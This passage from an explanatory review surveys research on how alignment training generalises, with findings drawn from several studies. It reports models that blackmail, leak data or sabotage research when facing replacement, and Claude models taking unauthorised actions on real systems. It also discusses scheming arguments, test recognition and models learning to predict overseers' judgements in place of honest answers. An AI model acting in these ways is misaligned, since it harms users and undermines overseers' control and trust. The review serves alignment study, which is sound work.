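$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(U\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid U)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(U)}.$$

Both assistants would state the same cheese preferences, so the first factor on the right is about 1 and the transcripts leave the odds unchanged. For the bird names, the last factor came from ordinary pretraining text, but Li and colleagues set it deliberately through the documents. Here the inductive bias that settles an underdetermined choice comes from earlier data, whereas for the sine wave it came from the form of the network's inputs.

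Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but the formula suggests where the method should fail. If the fine-tuning examples themselves favour one value, even slightly, the first factor can soon outweigh the second.

### An email agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In a test called agentic misalignment, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, and none resembled this scenario.

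The documents discussed a spec written for the subject. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the model without the documents, using answers that included written reasoning about the spec. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

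| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning alone produced 40 of the 47 percentage points of improvement.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did. But with the largest number of examples with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate was close to zero with or without the documents. Perhaps enough examples make the documents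 unnecessary, or perhaps the test had become too easy to show any remaining difference. Li and colleagues did only one training run at each size and think harder tests are needed to tell which explanation is right.

Another experiment tested whether a spec should explain its rules or just add more of them. Three specs shared the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added an explanation of the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided each rule into many subrules. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in reducing one type of failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

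### Advice as training data

Anthropic had found similar misconduct in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three staged scenarios, known as honeypots, that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. They first tried training it on situations much like the test. They generated tens of thousands of these, kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of them, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

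They then improved the responses by giving the assistant extra instructions while generating new transcripts, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant resisted in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and enlarging the dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

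A dataset of three million tokens did as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, despite being less similar to the test. In its conversations, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, typically because breaking a norm or evading oversight would help with a reasonable goal. The assistant uses no tools and faces no threats. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour.

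Anthropic's released models show the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate therefore overstated how well it would behave elsewhere, much as CLIP's score on sketches overstated how well it would handle unfamiliar styles.

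The success of the advice data may be consistent with the finding that harmful fine-tuning had its strongest effects on prompts close to the training requests, despite the apparent conflict. That study measured closeness by a model's activations, and two prompts about ethical dilemmas may produce similar activations even if one presents an inbox and the other asks for advice.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their best evidence comes from leaving out steps in the production of the advice data. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to match the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, barely below the original 22, so most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers rather than the subject of the conversations. But rewriting could have changed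 the advice, its tone and its thoroughness as well as its reasons, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

### Constitutions, stories and lists of traits

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. The stories narrated a character's reasons and inner calm as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological detail mattered or any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

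Documents were better than conversations for teaching the content of the constitution. Models trained on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers recalled fewer facts and made up more, possibly because a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, whereas a chat example in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact may teach it to make things up.

A model can recall a principle without acting on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026 on documents that described it as having good traits, and then on conversations that displayed them. Their early models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In Anthropic's experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Yet their answers changed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think,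 and some of this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The Gemini team spent weeks without success on the documents, which often damaged the model's other abilities. They eventually found that the conversations improved behaviour on all four of their alignment tests and the documents on most of them. The conversations also caused problems. To teach the model not to rush ahead with vague requests, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification, and it then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but the dataset had too few clear requests to distinguish "ask when the request is vague" from "always ask". The team reduced such problems by searching each dataset for overused patterns and mixing in ordinary conversations.

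### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third. Almost all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, so it did not determine what the model should do as an agent. They suggest that in such gaps a model reverts to what it learned from its pretraining data, so it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in science fiction might.

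The idea resembles the way image networks' outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. Here, though, the model falls back on a whole pattern of behaviour, and nobody has a way to calculate that pattern from the training data.

Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name from Claude to others chosen at random in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The sabotage rate was already quite high under the name Claude, and it rose considerably under the other names. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour to the name. It does not show where the behaviour under other names came from, because a model that learned bad habits from other training could also behave better when the prompt calls it Claude.

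Other results support the idea of a gap more directly. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests, and training on these exercises made the honeypot scores improve faster. This fits the view that chats without tools had not covered agentic situations. The stories also changed behaviour when the later fine-tuning stayed the same, as one would expect if the model falls back on its picture of how AIs behave. However, the stories might also have taught good conduct directly.

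The argument against the other two explanations is weaker. It rests on the finding that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not trained on the constitution. But that run used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it could not show whether training for other abilities had caused the problem.

If models fall back on pretraining expectations where safety data are scarce, documents that change those expectations should matter most there. The Qwen results are consistent with this, since the documents helped most when there were few fine-tuning examples. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports a consistent result in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, and later training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

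OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The company trained one model on about 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining* about AIs that behaved well, another on as many about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three were similar in size to its o4-mini model. They were then trained to reason through exercises such as mathematics and coding, but had no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on well-behaved AIs scored best and the one trained on badly behaved AIs scored worst, as expected. On most tests of conversation, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and on one the model trained on badly behaved AIs did better. On agentic tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

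The documents should have had a large effect, since there was no safety data to compete with them. Perhaps the training in reasoning had changed the models' default behaviour. The documents were also short scenarios in which an AI chooses between two actions, whereas Anthropic's described one character more fully. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw a clear reduction with 14 million tokens of stories, though in different models and tests. The hypothesis is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because we can't tell in advance which documents will have an effect.

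### Conflicting examples and missing rules

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how well the effect of documents survives less convenient fine-tuning. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can either follow a charter, which gives priority to the qualified crews with the fewest runs that year, or minimise the cost. The researchers trained models on documents about one kind of clerk or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both kinds would make the same choice.

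This experiment had the same design as the cheese experiment and produced the same result in a model with about 110 billion parameters. When the crew to choose under the charter was later not the cheapest, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, while the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk acted on the opposite motive. Although the documents had amounted to 190 million tokens, the first model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

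The result follows from the formula for the odds, though they call it surprising. The unchanged assignments are equally likely under both motives, so only the 164 changed ones are evidence about which motive is right. If each of these were twice as likely to come from a profit-seeking clerk as from one who follows the charter, together they would multiply the odds in favour of profit-seeking by $2^{164}$, about $2\times10^{49}$. Documents could hardly create prior odds large enough to outweigh that. An ideal reasoner would have switched motives completely, so the documents had more lasting effect than the formula suggests, especially in the second model.

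Real fine-tuning data come from many sources, so they are bound to contain some examples that conflict with the developer's intentions. The damage may also be hard to notice, because in ordinary conversation the model trained with 2 per cent conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them.

Documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion parameters. Some of this gain came from documents that showed a clerk applying those two clauses. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced these documents with general descriptions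 of the same length. In a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, fine-tuning on four rules made models less likely to follow four others that appeared only in the documents.

The charter documents had much less influence on the choice of crew when the model was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. When the model could reason in writing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes in its exact words, and then chose the cheapest crew. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also promoted. In the trading task, by contrast, the reward was equally compatible with both motives.

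Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, on artificial tasks, and they expect that large developers have better methods. Their strongest evidence is against relying on documents to make up for wrong or incomplete fine-tuning data.

### Staged tests and real incidents

Anthropic's assessment has become more cautious. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports failures of this kind as well as successes. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and highlighted the ones that worked best. Selecting versions by their honeypot scores also fits the training data to the honeypots, in a weak sense. This is less of a worry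 for the advice data because of its better result on the separate audit.

If a model behaved well in 1,000 independent test runs, we could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.5's 0 per cent misalignment rate on their agentic tests does not guarantee aligned behaviour in other situations.

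A model may also behave better because it has recognised a test. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the models in most of Anthropic's experiments, finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about it in pretraining. But a model can recognise an artificial situation it has not met before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a language model trained to translate activations into plain text. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the activations indicated that the model took the situation for a test, although its written output did not mention this.

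Anthropic also wrote the constitution, used Claude to produce the training data and designed the audit that measured the improvement. Outsiders cannot retrain Claude to check the results, but they can repeat the work of Li and colleagues, who used open models and released their code. However, that team also included Anthropic employees.

Events outside staged tests provide a further check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The evaluators had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and in the first three cases a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic blamed its operational security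 and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received this training.

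## Whether a fitted function reveals goals inside the network

When Anthropic attributes an incident to the pursuit of a narrow task, it describes how the model behaved. That leaves open whether the model has an internal goal, meaning a represented outcome that the network uses to select its outputs. On unfamiliar inputs, a network with such a goal may find new ways to reach the outcome, while a network with many separate habits may just become incoherent.

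### The loss function and the system's aims

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to destroy humanity, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training a system on a loss function does not give it the goal of minimizing that loss. The system may do well on the loss in training and pursue something else in a new environment. His precedent is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their explicit goal. A developer could therefore choose exactly the right loss and still get a system with the wrong goals.

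In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis accepts the factual claim, which holds even for a line fitted by least squares, but asks why anyone would expect otherwise. Davis traces the expectation to a theory in which training produces an inner agent and only partly copies the loss into it. Davis thinks it is more likely that someone will build an agent on purpose, using fitted functions as components.

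The game-playing program AlphaZero uses one fitted function to assign probabilities to moves and another to estimate who will win, and a search program written by people uses both to look ahead. Suppose someone builds a similar system to act in the real world, with a function that predicts how much money an action will add to a bank account. If the search finds that fraud raises the balance, the system will commit fraud. The fitted function would have generalised as expected from its data, and the fault would lie with the people who chose what it should predict.

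Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this settles. One pointed out that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the network behaves on the training distribution exactly as an ideal agent that wanted to minimise the loss would. In that limited sense the loss describes the network's aim, but it may not do so on other inputs.

Another reader objected that the word "function" doesn't specify how the network computes its outputs. Davis quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compared people who believe in inner agents to people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars. The reader replied that looking ahead is so useful in a game like chess that it would be surprising if accurate networks didn't do it at all.

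### A table and a search

A small game shows why it matters how a function is computed. A position is two pairs of numbers, written $(a,b\mid c,d)$. The player picks the left or right pair, the opponent picks the lower number in that pair, and the player scores that number. Suppose the training data contain three positions.

| Position | Score from left | Score from right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
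| (3, 5 \| 1, 9) | 3 | 1 | left |
| (2, 8 \| 4, 6) | 2 | 4 | right |
| (6, 7 \| 0, 9) | 6 | 0 | left |

A lookup program stores these three answers. For a new position, it copies the answer from the stored position with the smallest squared distance to it. A search program looks two moves ahead. It works out the opponent's reply to each choice and picks the side with the higher resulting score. Both programs answer all three training positions correctly.

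The two programs choose differently at the position $(3,0\mid 1,9)$. Its squared distances from the stored positions are 25, 83 and 59, so the lookup program copies "left" from the nearest one and scores 0. The search program picks "right" and scores 1.

The search program also has a step that compares outcomes. If we change that step to favour the score closest to 5, the program pursues the new target in every position, including ones it has never been run on. No single edit to the lookup program would have this effect, because the lookup program doesn't calculate scores.

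If every number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 positions. A table with the right answer for each would compute the same function as the search, so no test within the game could distinguish them. Only the search would have an internal goal in the sense defined above. Nobody could store such a table for chess or conversation, so a network that does well on many new inputs must use a more compact method, which might be search or a large set of rules of thumb.

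### The counting argument for scheming

An internal goal would be most dangerous in an AI that hid it. Carlsmith (2023) calls this possibility "scheming" in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer understands how its developers train it and performs well in training in order to gain power later. It might want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time. Whatever it wants, behaving well may protect its goal from further training until it can act freely.

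Carlsmith sets out an argument for expecting schemers:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than possible non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming protects a model's goals from training. Carlsmith doubts that it always would, because training may keep changing the goals of a model that schemes. A schemer behaves the same in training whatever its ultimate goal is, so nothing in training keeps that goal from changing. If scheming does not protect a goal, fewer goals give a model a reason to scheme.

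Carlsmith is also unsure about the last step. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't say where Bob will eat without knowing which food he prefers. Gradient descent might likewise favour one kind of model even if there are many more of the other. Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model somewhat better than humans that has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long and varied tasks.

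### The same count applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning implies neural networks should always overfit. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but an overfitted network can do anything on those inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

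They illustrate this with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions give the right answer to all 992 examples but differ from one another on other problems. A function chosen from these at random would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new problem right, and about a 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ chance of getting at least half of all new problems right. Yet the trained network generalised to new problems.

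Networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-back data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many also had parameters close to those of networks that generalise well.

So counting functions and treating them as equally likely gives very wrong predictions. This failure refutes the strict form of Carlsmith's last step, which Carlsmith did not endorse. Belrose and Pope think it also refutes the hazy form, because there seem to be many ways to overfit as well as many ways to scheme. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

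However, an overfitted adder is easier to detect than a schemer. It gives wrong sums on new problems from the training distribution, so an ordinary test exposes it, whereas a schemer and an honest model would give the same answers on such a test. The success of neural networks on new data shows that training has a strong inductive bias, but not which of these two models that bias favours.

The remedy from CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels, would not help either, because a schemer would collect the coin.

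### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the overfitting argument mistakenly counts functions instead of the algorithms that compute them. Suppose programs are strings of 1,000 random bits, and describing a straight line takes 100 bits while storing a set of data points individually takes 500. Every string that starts with the right 100 bits computes the line, whatever comes after, so a fraction $2^{-100}$ of all strings compute it.

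Programs that store the points can do anything elsewhere, so they compute an enormous number of different functions. But each must start with the 500 bits of stored data, so together they make up only about $2^{-500}$ of all strings. A random string is therefore $2^{400}$ times as likely to compute the line as to store the points. The count now predicts generalisation, for much the same reason that simple functions have more parameter settings in a neural network.

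A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay applied this to scheming. A program that contains "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, is shorter than one that spells out "the goal is helpfulness". Let $h$ be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal and $q$ the share of random goals that would motivate scheming. Let $d$ be the number of bits for any machinery that only a schemer needs. The ratio of schemers to honest programs is then

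$$q\cdot 2^{\,h-d}.$$

The result depends on whether $h$ is larger than $d$, and Carlsmith gives a reason to think $h$ is small. Any capable model already represents concepts such as honesty and reward, so adopting one as a goal only requires pointing to it. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to a typical one. Schemers would then outnumber honest programs only if $d$ were below 50, even if every random goal motivated scheming.

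A schemer has to work out that behaving well now serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether it could escape. This seems to take more than 50 bits of machinery, but a very capable model may need most of that machinery for ordinary planning anyway, and the shared part doesn't count towards $d$. Nobody has a good estimate of how many bits scheming adds beyond that.

Counting bits also leaves out running time. Carlsmith considers a network with at most 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation. Even representing a concept like honesty from scratch would take at most a millionth of the parameters of a very large model. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase that disadvantage by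 putting models under time pressure. But the guess compares a share of computing time with a share of parameters, and nobody knows how much each matters relative to the other in gradient descent.

No one has shown that gradient descent picks networks the way random bits pick programs, an objection Belrose raised in the discussion. Hubinger agreed that a count over the actual parameters of neural networks would be better, but thought that researchers do not yet understand those parameters well enough to do this.

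### Choosing what to count

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. Suppose a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and we want to know how likely a random chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Without knowing how the chord is chosen, we have no reason to prefer one of these answers.

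A reader replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of possible goals. The essay's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would produce one with legs. Yet evolution produced legs repeatedly because it selected for them. The author conceded that counting can provide some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers train the system.

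That seems right. Counting arbitrary goals is a poor way to argue that we should expect schemers, but the weakness of that argument is not a good reason to put their probability at one in a thousand.

### Goals as parts and goals as descriptions

Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that counting goals makes sense only if a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. They doubt that training would produce this separation, because keeping the machinery general enough for any goal would take a lot of the network's resources when training rewards only one task. They regard a goal as a short description of a pattern of behaviour. On this view, there is no fact about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots beyond what it snaps at.

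They also argue that an explicit internal objective need not determine what a system does. In one example, a hospital program uses a language model to propose $N$ plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The result depends on which plans the language model proposes as well as on the objective. If $N$ is very large, the program is likely to pick a plan that exploits quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the room endlessly and never operating. They see no reason to expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

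The hospital example supports the view that finding an objective inside a network would not be enough to predict its behaviour. But it doesn't show that behaviour in training reveals the goal, because the lookup program and the search program behaved identically there. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is a major open question which learned patterns determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

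### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can also look for planning directly. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, a program similar in design to AlphaZero. They removed its external search and studied only the network that assigns a probability to each legal move. This network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when choosing each move in a single pass.

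A network might play chess this well by recognising patterns alone. To find positions where patterns are probably not enough, researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on the third move, counting each player's turn separately.

In their main test, the researchers chose a small change to the puzzle position that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the output changed, that square had carried information the network needed.

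Replacing the layer 10 activations of the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe could read the third move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. The interventions show that the network uses information about future moves. The probe alone would be weak evidence of this, as the orbit experiments showed.

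The puzzles are atypical chess positions. Most of the selected puzzles involve a capture on the square where the first move landed, often after a sacrifice, and the results were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, confirmed that look-ahead depends heavily on the position. Cruz also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and represents several possible lines of play.

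*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that the network appears to solve in its middle layers but then gets wrong. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles could show whether look-ahead had failed. The study concludes that look-ahead still works, but learned preferences for certain moves override it. An observer who knew only that the network looks ahead would therefore sometimes predict the wrong move.

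These findings are consistent with seeing training as function fitting. In AlphaZero's design, the network learns to match moves that the external search found, and looking ahead is one way to match them. But the findings also blur Davis's distinction between fitted components and a human-written search, because here a fitted component does some looking ahead itself.

The experiments show that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, but they do not reveal a goal, because they did not isolate a representation of winning that ranks those moves. In the number game, this would be like finding the opponent's replies inside the search program without finding the step that compares scores.

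### Planning without a search program to copy

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, so one might expect it to imitate a search. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported planning in an agent that had no search results to learn from. It had learned Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes boxes onto targets, through ordinary reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search program.

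Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these readings formed a map of a planned route. The agent refined the route over successive internal steps and could solve more levels when given extra computing time. The researchers could steer the agent along a different route by altering the activations to represent it.

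This is stronger evidence of planning than consistent behaviour would be. It still does not fully establish the agent's goal, because putting boxes on targets solves every Sokoban level. The plans show how the agent puts boxes on targets, but not what it would plan for in a game where doing so no longer earned reward.

### When the same behaviour is optimal for two goals

Even a perfect planner can have the wrong goal. For example, a program for the number game could pick the pair whose numbers are closest together. In the three training positions, the gaps on the left and right are 2 and 8, 6 and 2, and 1 and 9, so it picks left, right and left, as the score-seeking program does. In the position $(0,0\mid 8,9)$, it picks left and scores 0, while the score-seeking program picks right and scores 8.

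*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde U$ another goal. Training is ambiguous between them if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. The two goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every optimal policy for $\tilde U$ performs very badly on $U$.

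If a training method may produce any agent that is optimal by $U$ on the training distributions, it may produce one that skilfully pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere, because the two goals call for the same behaviour in training. Such an agent would remain capable in new situations but pursue $\tilde U$ there.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the training method may produce any such agent. Real training has inductive biases that may exclude some of them, so the theorem doesn't give a probability that training will go wrong. It does show that good behaviour in training is not enough to guarantee that it won't.

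The paper is mainly about honesty. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, using only code that the engineer can judge reliably. On all of that code, the model earns the same reward whether its goal is to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer will think. The two goals lead to different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, but the engineer cannot label those examples correctly, so more training data of the same kind would not help.

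The paper proves that if the engineer's mistakes in the training labels follow a pattern the model can learn, every fully capable agent will predict the engineer's judgement instead of answering honestly, because repeating the errors earns more reward. This proof does not assume that training is indifferent between agents.

### Studying data and internal structure together

If two goals produce the same behaviour in training, evidence to tell them apart has to come from the network's internals or from knowledge of what training favours. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that AI alignment requires understanding both. Developers currently shape a model by choosing its training data. The data shape the model's internal algorithms, which determine what it does in new situations. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance, because two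 networks can do equally well in training with different algorithms.

They also argue that removing the ambiguity from the data might not be enough. Their evidence comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that applies to neural networks. Compare the intended solution with a simpler, misaligned one. Suppose the simpler solution has an average loss that is higher by $\varepsilon$ and a complexity that is lower by $\kappa$. The measure of complexity is small when many nearby parameter settings work about equally well. After $n$ examples, the log odds in favour of the simpler solution are approximately

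$$\kappa\ln n-\varepsilon n.$$

If $\kappa=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the simpler solution remains more probable until $n$ reaches about 9,100. The trade-off is similar to the one that made grass a useful shortcut for identifying cows when there were few examples.

The formula describes Bayesian inference with large amounts of data, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers first approached a simple solution and then moved to a more complex one with a lower loss. The formula would suggest this order if further training had the same effect as more examples. However, the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its data. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler.

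Critics could answer that machine learning has advanced by trial and error without such a theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this with steam engines, which engineers first developed by tinkering. As pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safe design came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison supports their argument that theory may become necessary, but it can't show that a usable theory of neural networks exists.

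Their claim that differences in generalisation come from differences in internal structure is also true almost by definition, since the parameters determine every output. It is harder to say whether anyone can read that structure well enough to predict behaviour that tests have missed. Jenner and colleagues knew what kind of computation to look for, because people have been writing chess programs that look ahead for decades, and each puzzle came with the correct sequence of moves. Someone searching a language model for a hidden goal has no such known answer to check against.
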